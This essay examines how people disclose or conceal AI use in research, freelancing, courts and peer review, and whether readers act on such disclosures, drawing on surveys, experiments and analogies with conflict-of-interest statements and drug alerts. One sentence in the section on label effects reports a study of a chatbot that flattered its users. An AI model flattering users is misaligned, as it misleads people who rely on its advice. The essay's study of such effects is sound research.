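*Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026) compares undisclosed AI use to the used-car market described by the economist George Akerlof. Buyers who can't tell good cars from bad will pay only an average price, so owners of good cars stop selling. Appointment committees and journal editors face a similar problem when they can't tell AI-assisted work from unassisted work, and they may select people who are good at using AI rather than people who are good at research.

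Disclosing AI use benefits the research system as a whole but hurts the person who discloses. Castellacci and colleagues cite a finding that revealing AI help lowered the perceived quality of a manuscript by 0.32 points on a five-point scale. Similarly, if twenty expert witnesses use AI and only two say so, a solicitor looking for an expert sees two AI users and eighteen people who apparently work unaided. The two lose business to competitors who also used AI, and next year they may not disclose it either.

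People who have not used AI usually cannot prove it. By contrast, a restaurant with a good hygiene rating can prove it, so one that doesn't display its rating probably has a bad one. *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026) argues that observers will suspect a person who reports "no AI use" of hiding it, and will treat her more harshly than someone they have watched working without AI. Honest non-users therefore gain little from reporting that they did not use AI, and users who say nothing can stay hidden among them.

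Castellacci and colleagues conclude that disclosure must be mandatory, standardised and verifiable. I think verifiability matters most, since few authors declared AI use even when BMJ Group made its disclosure question mandatory.

Voluntary disclosure has become more common in economics, although the argument predicts that it should stay rare. Fourie (2026), in *AI and the research assistant*, examined 24 series of working papers, which are drafts that economists circulate before publication. In the series run by institutions such as universities and central banks, the share of papers disclosing AI use rose from zero in 2022 to about one in six in 2026. But AI use is still under-reported. Only about one in eight of the papers that a detector flagged for AI-like prose disclosed any AI use.

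About four in five of the economics disclosures that Fourie could classify mentioned coding, data work, analysis or mathematical derivation, whereas authors in machine learning and medicine mostly disclosed help with writing. Perhaps economists are less embarrassed to admit using a model for data cleaning than for writing.

Fourie also offers a model that includes conscience and the reader's suspicions. In a team of n authors, each prefers to disclose if

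b > (s ÷ n) × (1 − r)

where b is the personal discomfort of staying silent, s is the stigma attached to the person who used the AI, and r is the probability, in readers' minds, that a paper without a disclosure used AI anyway. If readers think that 20 percent of silent papers used AI, a lone author who discloses takes on 80 percent of the stigma. If they think that 80 percent did, she takes on only 20 percent, since she is telling them little that they had not assumed.

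The embarrassment is divided by n, the number of authors, because a statement such as "we used AI" does not say which author did. This predicts that large teams disclose more often, but in the raw figures solo papers disclosed most, and when Fourie compared papers by the same economist, team size made no significant difference. The test is fairly weak because most of the information comes from about four series, but it gives no support to the idea that people disclose more when they can share the embarrassment.

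### Waiting for someone to ask

Some people deliberately stay silent about using AI for reasons other than fear. Hwang, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission*, interviewed 41 freelancers about what they tell clients. Sixteen disclosed AI use only if the client asked, and three avoided disclosing it. Eight decided case by case, nine disclosed it while stressing that AI had only assisted them, and five volunteered that they used it.

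Most of those who kept quiet did so because they thought raising the subject was unnecessary or awkward, not because they feared the client's reaction. One compared it to discussing with your boss which software you use to send emails. Nearly two-thirds of the workers also believed that clients could usually recognise AI use from the finished work, so they took a client's silence as acceptance. But the 145 clients Hwang and colleagues surveyed rated their confidence in recognising AI at an average of 3.11 on a five-point scale, so some of those who seemed to consent must not have noticed the AI use.

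About 26 percent of clients wanted workers to disclose AI use without being asked, but only about 9 percent of workers said they would. Clients also consistently regarded generating ideas as a major use, whereas many workers thought it minor if it happened early, during brainstorming. If a rule asks people to declare "substantial" uses, these workers would leave out early idea generation, the contribution most likely to change a decision, and believe they had complied.

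All these figures come from asking people directly, and people may hold back in an interview as well. A standard technique for sensitive questions gives them cover. Suppose ICML had told each reviewer under its ban to toss a coin in private, answer "yes" after heads whatever the truth, and answer honestly after tails. Nobody could tell what a particular "yes" meant. If 65 percent answered "yes", the organisers would know that about 50 points came from heads, and could estimate the true rate as

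(0.65 − 0.50) ÷ 0.50 = 30 percent

When Kim, Deng and colleagues asked directly, 22.5 percent admitted using a model. The difference between the two figures would estimate deliberate concealment, because a reviewer who had forgotten would answer "no" in both surveys. But with the same 732 respondents, the margin of error would grow from about 3 percentage points to about 7, so the 7.5-point gap in this invented example might be due to chance.

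### Ideas that people remember as their own

People often forget what came from AI, even when they have no reason to lie. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) asked 184 people to think of five solutions to each of eight problems, such as plastic waste in the oceans, and then to write a sentence about each solution. Participants could use a chatbot for half of the ideas and half of the sentences, in every combination. When they had the chatbot, they could only paste in its text and delete parts of it, so the source was clear.

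About a week later, participants saw their 40 sentences again, mixed with 20 new ones. For each sentence they recognised, they said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI, and likewise for the wording. Fewer than one in ten had guessed that the study would test their memory.

| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Named the source of the idea correctly | Named the source of the sentence correctly |
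|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| AI | Participant | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Participant | AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |

The second row is the grants officer's version A, in which the model supplies the objection and she writes the letter. These participants did worse than the 50 percent expected from guessing, claiming about 62 percent of the AI's ideas as their own. Many said they had judged by the writing style, which would explain why they assumed an idea was theirs when the sentence sounded like them. Participants also made the opposite error, crediting the AI with 36 percent of their own ideas when it had written them up.

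Asking people how sure they are would not help much. In the second row, they rated their confidence at 80 out of 100 on average, compared with 85 when they had worked alone, and more confident answers were no more likely to be right.

The experiment probably exaggerates forgetting in one respect, because participants produced forty small ideas in little over an hour, none of which mattered. A judge may well remember where she found the argument that settled a case. On the other hand, authors often fill in a disclosure form months after the conversation in which a chatbot suggested their hypothesis. Zindulka and colleagues also point out that a journal may require a disclosure for a manuscript written before the rule existed.

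People sometimes understate the AI's part without either forgetting it or setting out to hide it. Ahmetoglu and colleagues mention a proposed "ghostwriter effect", in which people play down the AI's role. Loi lists four ways in which an honest scholar can do this. She can define "minimal" help broadly, discount early conversations because she later rewrote everything, compare herself with someone who accepts whatever the chatbot says, or write only that she "consulted" AI tools. None of these is quite a lie, and someone who relies on one for long enough may come to believe it.

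### When there is no moment of use to report

A disclosure rule assumes that a person decided to use AI. *Visible Adoption, Untracked Contribution* (Parreira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) studies a course at Cornell Tech where that assumption has started to fail. Students build interactive devices and keep their work on GitHub, a site for storing code and its history. Throughout, the course allowed students to use generative AI but required them to cite it.

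| Year of the course | Projects that named an AI tool | Projects that said what a tool contributed |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0% | 0% |
| 2023 | 36% | 23% |
| 2025 | 66% | 42% |

By 2025, the course gave every student a project folder that already contained instructions for AI assistants and settings for GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as people type. Parreira and colleagues argue that even a fully compliant student then has nothing to "disclose", because she never chose to use a separate tool.

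That goes a little too far, since a student who asks Copilot for a function can still say so. The claim is more convincing for suggestions that appear unasked while she types. The gap between 66 and 42 percent is also hard to interpret. Some students built devices that run on language models, such as a talking lamp, and the search for tool names would count descriptions of those components as well as disclosures of AI help.

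Some federal judges also overlook their own use of AI. Some who told Jaitley and colleagues that they had used an AI tool also said that they did not use AI in their work. For many of them, the tool was probably a feature of a legal database they had used for years. A rule could address this by requiring judges to report what software did rather than which tools they used, with questions such as "Did any software suggest a case to you that you then relied on?" A judge can answer that without deciding whether her database counts as AI.

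### Remedies for each cause

The best direct evidence is for structured forms, which mainly help people who are willing to disclose but don't know what to include. DAISY made authors' statements more complete, but its test did not compare those statements with what the authors had done. Asking people on the day they do the work, rather than at submission, should reduce memory errors.

Safe harbours, which let people admit to AI use without punishment, make honesty less risky. Hwang and colleagues showed client policies to 100 other freelancers and found them more willing to disclose under policies that encouraged AI. Under a ban, the freelancers often concluded that they should stay silent, because disclosure would only confirm misconduct. The study recorded what people said they would do, rather than what they did. A safe harbour also removes only the formal punishment, so it would not have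 helped the professor whose students trusted him less even though he had broken no rule.

Telling the overseer but not the public might do more to encourage disclosure, because fewer people could think badly of the discloser. Authors declare AI use more often on confidential submission forms than in published papers, though this may be partly because the forms ask about it. A hospital or an audit firm could offer its staff this confidentiality, but an expert witness can't have it because the opposing lawyer needs to see what she discloses.

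Automatic logs are the obvious answer to forgetting, but a log that depends on the user's cooperation has the same weakness as a disclosure. In the Cornell course files, students were invited to keep a record of their AI use, but Parreira and colleagues could not confirm that anyone did. They also searched the project histories for the credit lines that some AI coding programs add to the work they submit, and found none in any year.

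Random checks discourage deliberate silence by raising the chance of exposure. The food scientist would give a full answer only if that chance were above 20 percent. If a check uncovers a hidden contribution half the time, the court would have to check more than 40 percent of experts. A severe penalty can seem attractive because it reduces the number of checks needed: if exposure cost her over £80,000 instead of £20,000, the court could check 10 percent.

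But it would affect many people who had acted in good faith. Researchers disagree about how to judge a missing disclosure. Bradford reports that He and Bu described authors' reluctance as a "cautious approach", while Alex Glynn called it "a lie". Zindulka and colleagues' results suggest that it is often neither, because people forget that the idea came from an AI. If an overseer compared logs with disclosures for 100 people who had put an AI's idea into their own words, about 60 might have claimed the idea in good faith. A mismatch between log and disclosure is a good reason to ask the decision-maker how she examined the idea. It is poor evidence of dishonesty unless the overseer also finds something that forgetting can't explain, such as a log that she deleted after learning of the check.

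## Whether readers use disclosures or stop noticing them

Even a complete and honest disclosure helps only if the overseer reads it and then checks something she would otherwise not have checked. Editors and reviewers told Ahmetoglu and colleagues that they mostly have to trust authors' statements. One said "there is no proof in any sense", and some worried that a statement like "used to improve grammar" could hide a much larger contribution from AI.

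No published experiment seems to have tested whether the level of detail in AI disclosures affects how well editors, judges, clinicians or auditors find errors or signs of over-reliance. This is the main gap in the evidence, because every rule about the right level of detail assumes that readers will use it. The experiment would not be hard to design. Schroter, Pakpoor and colleagues, in *Effect of Different Financial Competing Interest Statements on Readers' Perceptions*, tested how UK physicians reacted to clinical articles with different statements about the authors' financial interests. A journal could instead vary the statement about AI and plant a known error in each article.

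### Experts who check work labelled as AI

In the closest existing test, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026, *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a pupil's exercise graded 5 out of 10 and asked what grade it deserved. About half read that a colleague had given the 5, and the rest that an AI system had. The 5 was always wrong, because the fair grade was 8 in one version and 2 in the other. The teachers could work this out from a list that marked each of the pupil's five answers as right or wrong.

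When the grade of 5 was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague ended up an average of 1.38 points from the fair grade, compared with 1.58 points for those who thought it came from AI. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the AI label increased that distance by 0.30 points, or 22 percent. When the 5 was too generous, the label made no detectable difference. So an AI label can make an expert less likely to correct a mistake, even an obvious one.

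Goulas and colleagues think the teachers interpreted the AI's strictness as competence. But the teachers rated the AI as less able than a colleague in both versions, so I doubt this is the whole explanation. The teachers were also judging the AI's output directly, whereas an editor or a judge usually sees a human's decision that already incorporates the AI's contribution.

Telling readers about an AI tool's mistakes may help more than just labeling its use, though experiments disagree. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) found that explicit warnings made people less likely to adopt an AI's bias in medical decisions. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), people used an AI adviser to try to spot lies in game-show transcripts. A poor adviser made them less accurate than they were alone, until they learned how poor it was. But *Transparency in AI-assisted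 systems impacts human decisions* (Psychonomic Society) reports that when more than 600 people without medical training looked for cancer in mammograms, greater transparency about the computer aid made their decisions worse. A typical author's statement names the tool but not how often it is wrong, so it has neither effect.

### Labels that mark the passage and include the prompt

The best evidence that disclosure can help a checker find mistakes comes from programming. *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (2024) had 28 people, mostly students, repair faulty Java programs written by GitHub Copilot. The 14 who were told that Copilot had written the code fixed 58 percent of the bugs, compared with 45 percent for the other 14, and reported working harder. Of those who weren't told, 11 never realised that the code came from AI. The study was small,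 and everyone in it knew that their job was to find and fix bugs, whereas an editor reading a disclosure doesn't know whether there are any mistakes to find.

Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tested a label that combined attribution at the tool, passage and prompt levels. They tracked the eyes of 32 software professionals reviewing short Python files. Humans had written all the code, but the label on some passages named an invented AI tool and gave a prompt. Each passage had the label for some participants and not for others.

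Participants spent longer looking at labelled code, up to 60 percent longer for a complicated passage of 25 lines. Many said they had also read it more thoroughly, but their eyes jumped about as far at a time as before, which suggests that they had not. Khojah and colleagues planted faults in the files but did not count how many the participants found, so it is unclear whether the extra time helped them find faults.

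Fourteen participants used the prompt, and seven of them treated it as a specification and checked the code against it. That is a sensible way to test code, but it would not expose undue influence in the grants officer's case. She asked for the application's main weaknesses and the model supplied one, so an inspector who compared her request with the reply would find that the model had done what she asked.

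### Readers who know and readers who guess

*LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the situation of someone reading a research paper. Its 69 participants, nearly all of them well informed about language models, each rated three abstracts of machine-learning papers, one written by humans, one edited by a model, and one written by a model from the full paper. Some participants knew which was which, and the others had to guess. Those who guessed were right 35 times out of 98, hardly better than the one in three expected by chance, and recognised only 3 of the 33 abstracts written by a model.

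Readers also rated how far they trusted each abstract, on a scale from −2 to 2.

| Abstract | Average trust, readers who guessed | Average trust, readers who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Written by humans | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| Written by humans, edited by AI | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| Written by AI | 0.51 | 0.54 |

Akpinar and colleagues conclude that openness itself raises trust. The last row hardly supports this, and they tested whether each score was above zero rather than whether the two groups differed. Still, the trust penalty found in other experiments does not appear here, perhaps because every abstract was labeled, including the human-written ones, so nobody stood out for disclosing AI use.

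The readers' comments are more useful for predicting what an overseer would do. Readers who had to guess who had written the abstract looked for clues such as clumsy English or unnecessary jargon, while those who knew complained about missing numbers and unclear results. If editors behave the same way, a disclosure could save them from guessing who wrote the text and leave more attention for the science. But the readers did not have to find errors, so the experiment cannot show that disclosure would have helped them catch more.

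When a label doesn't say how much the AI did, readers may make their own assumptions. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which people distrusted headlines labelled as AI-generated, even true ones, because they assumed that AI had written the whole text. AI systems that review papers apparently distinguish degrees of use. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) reports that they showed no bias against authors who disclosed AI assistance, but all of them penalised a disclosure that AI had done all the work. AI reviewers don't tire of reading disclosures, but lowering a paper's score doesn't identify what went wrong.

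### Unearned trust in work without a label

When only some items carry a warning, people find the others more believable. Psychologists call this the *implied truth effect*, and *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) notes that it persists even after people are given an explanation of the labelling policy. AI labels can have a similar effect. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) summarises a study in which labels on AI-generated pictures made people less inclined to believe the accompanying claims, whether true or false. People also became more receptive to false claims illustrated with human-made pictures.

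These were social media posts, and an editor who knows that authors under-report AI use may be more careful. But the danger is greater for disclosures than for labels a platform applies itself, because authors decide whether to disclose. If an editor reads "we used a chatbot" on one paper and nothing on the next, she may check the second less carefully, even though its authors used the same chatbot.

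Readers may notice and believe a label without changing what they conclude. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed policy messages to 1,601 Americans. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages*, reports that the messages moved opinion by almost 10 percentage points on average whether the label named AI or a human expert, and that most participants believed the label. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on a chatbot that flattered its users. A plain statement that the chatbot was AI made no measurable difference, while more explicit warnings about flattery slightly lowered people's trust in it but had little effect on how far they followed its advice.

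Asking editors or judges in a survey whether they notice or value disclosures would therefore reveal little about whether they use them. Most of the label experiments also relied on members of the public. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) notes that an experiment on trust in researchers did the same, and that editors and reviewers might respond differently.

### An analogy with conflicts of interest

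Medical journals have much longer experience with conflict-of-interest disclosures than with AI disclosures. Authors report payments from companies and other interests that might bias them. *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) describes a randomised trial at the Annals of Emergency Medicine, with 838 reviewers and 1,480 real manuscripts. Some reviewers of each manuscript received the authors' declarations, and others did not.

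The declarations made no difference to the scores. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average was 2.74 with them and 2.70 without. When a paper's authors had declared a conflict, reviewers who received the declaration scored the paper slightly more favorably, at 2.96 compared with 2.85, but that difference could be due to chance. The trial was large enough to detect a change of 0.4 points, the smallest that the journal's editors thought would affect a decision. Yet 78 percent of the reviewers who received a declaration and answered a follow-up survey remembered seeing it. Reviewers also strongly believed that they could correct for a conflict once they knew about it.

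The analogy to AI disclosure is close, since the readers were real peer reviewers doing their ordinary work. John and colleagues point out that nobody had told the reviewers what to do about a conflict, such as examining the methods more closely or calling in another expert. A reviewer who reads that a chatbot "improved the writing" has the same problem. The comparison is weaker for detailed AI disclosures, because "a language model suggested the analysis by age" gives the reviewer something specific to check, whereas a payment from a drug company raises only a vague doubt about the whole paper. The reviewers may also have been right to leave their scores unchanged, if the papers with declared conflicts were no worse than the others.

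Disclosure can also change the behaviour of the person who makes it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that advisers who disclosed a conflict of interest could give more biased advice than those who kept it quiet, while the people they advised did not discount the advice enough. They suggest two reasons:

- *Moral licensing*: having warned the client, the adviser feels entitled to exaggerate.
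- *Strategic exaggeration*: the adviser expects the client to discount the advice and inflates it to compensate.

Strategic exaggeration probably doesn't carry over to AI, because it depends on an adviser who gains by pushing the client in one direction. In Deck and Tracy's experiment in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, advisers wanted clients to overvalue a jar of coins. A doctor has nothing to gain from a wrong diagnosis. Moral licensing might carry over in another form, if a lawyer feels less need to check her citations because she has warned the judge with an AI notice on the first page. Nobody seems to have tested this. Requiring a signed certification along with the disclosure may reduce the temptation to skip the check.

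Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, report that laboratory experiments have produced mixed results on whether disclosure works, and that feedback, sanctions and professional norms may reduce its bad effects. They argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. In medicine, bias is often unintentional. Much undue influence from AI is also unintentional, which makes it harder for a reader to know how far to discount what the decision-maker says.

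### An analogy with alerts that doctors override

Hospital software warns doctors when two drugs may interact badly, and doctors dismiss most of the warnings. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* found that doctors at one hospital overrode 92 percent of 7,098 alerts, even though the software issued only about 8 alerts for every 100 orders. Override rates ranged from 58 to 95 percent in the early studies it cites and from 91 to 96 percent in the recent ones.

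A high override rate does not prove fatigue, because the doctors may be right. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, only 28 of 382 alerts (7.3 percent) were clinically relevant. The sample came from drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the share is probably higher for alerts in general. A doctor who dismissed every alert in the sample without reading it would have been right 93 percent of the time, but would have missed the 28 relevant ones. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) explains that false alarms can make overriding a habit, so that doctors miss the alerts that could prevent harm.

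As with alerts, people probably stop investigating AI disclosures that rarely reveal a problem. Unlike an alert, a disclosure doesn't warn of a particular danger, and an editor can pass over it without clicking anything, so the journal can't use an override rate to detect when she has stopped looking. But a disclosure also doesn't interrupt her work, so it may irritate her less.

### Tired writers and tired readers

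Disclosure fatigue leads writers to paste in stock statements and readers to skip even careful ones. Each problem can cause the other. Authors who suspect that nobody reads their statements have less reason to write them carefully, and editors have less reason to read statements when most are stock phrases.

Some evidence suggests that writers tire of writing disclosures, such as the identical statement in 95 conference submissions. Repetition alone doesn't prove this, since a stock statement can also be accurate. The rules also encourage stock statements. Mohapatra and Pruthi examined the policies of four major computing societies and found that none specifies which details a disclosure should include. The societies have made only minor changes to these policies since 2023.

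Measuring fatigue among readers requires following them over time. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) separates a person's immediate response to an algorithm from the effect of having used it before, which it calls habituation. The same idea works for disclosures:

effect on the hundredth file = effect on a newcomer + change caused by reading the first ninety-nine

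A journal could test whether editors tire of disclosures by showing disclosures to one randomly chosen group for six months and to another group only in the final week. In that week, both groups would handle the same papers with planted errors. If the group with six months of exposure followed up fewer of the disclosures that pointed to an error, habituation would be the likely cause. No long-run experiment of this kind on AI disclosures seems to exist, so it is unknown whether their effects fade or how quickly.

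### A notice on 90 percent of files or on 5 percent

Even a reader who always notices disclosures gains little from one that appears on nearly everything. Suppose the heritage fund refuses 1,000 applications a year, and in 20 of them the AI assistant supplied a reason that the officer never checked. An inspector has time to examine 50 files. The fund could require the notice "AI was used in this case", which would appear on 900 files, or "AI supplied a reason for this decision", which would appear on 50. Assume for now that every officer answers honestly, so all 20 of those refusals carry whichever notice the fund requires.

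| How the inspector chooses 50 files | Bad refusals she can expect to find |
|---|---|
| At random from all 1,000 | 1 |
| At random from the 900 marked "AI was used" | 1.1 |
| The 50 marked "AI supplied a reason" | 20 |

With honest answers, the most that a notice can do is multiply her success rate by

1 ÷ share of files that carry the notice

The limit is 1 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 1.1 for the first notice and 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20 for the second. For the disclosures Mohapatra and Pruthi counted, it would be 2.5 at EMNLP, where 40 percent of papers had one, and about 1.6 at ICLR, where 64 percent did.

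The success rate also affects whether she keeps looking. If she followed up the common notice, she would find a bad refusal in 1 of every 45 files, a much lower rate than in the hospital sample, where 1 in 14 alerts was relevant. She would find one in 2 of every 5 files by following up the rarer notice.

Some officers will answer dishonestly or misremember. Suppose the notice still appears on 50 files, but officers mistake the AI's reason for their own in 12 of the 20 bad refusals, as people in the memory experiment did about 60 percent of the time. The inspector would then find 8 bad refusals instead of 20, which is still far better than 1.1. But the other 12 would be among the 950 files without a notice, and she would miss them if she relied on notices alone.

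To be useful, notices must also be rare because the disclosure question covers few uses of AI, rather than because people don't disclose. Authors declared AI use on 5.7 percent of BMJ Group manuscripts, but the question covered any use, and many who used AI probably didn't say so. If those who disclose are mostly the careful ones, an editor who checks only their papers will find fewer problems than one who picks papers at random.
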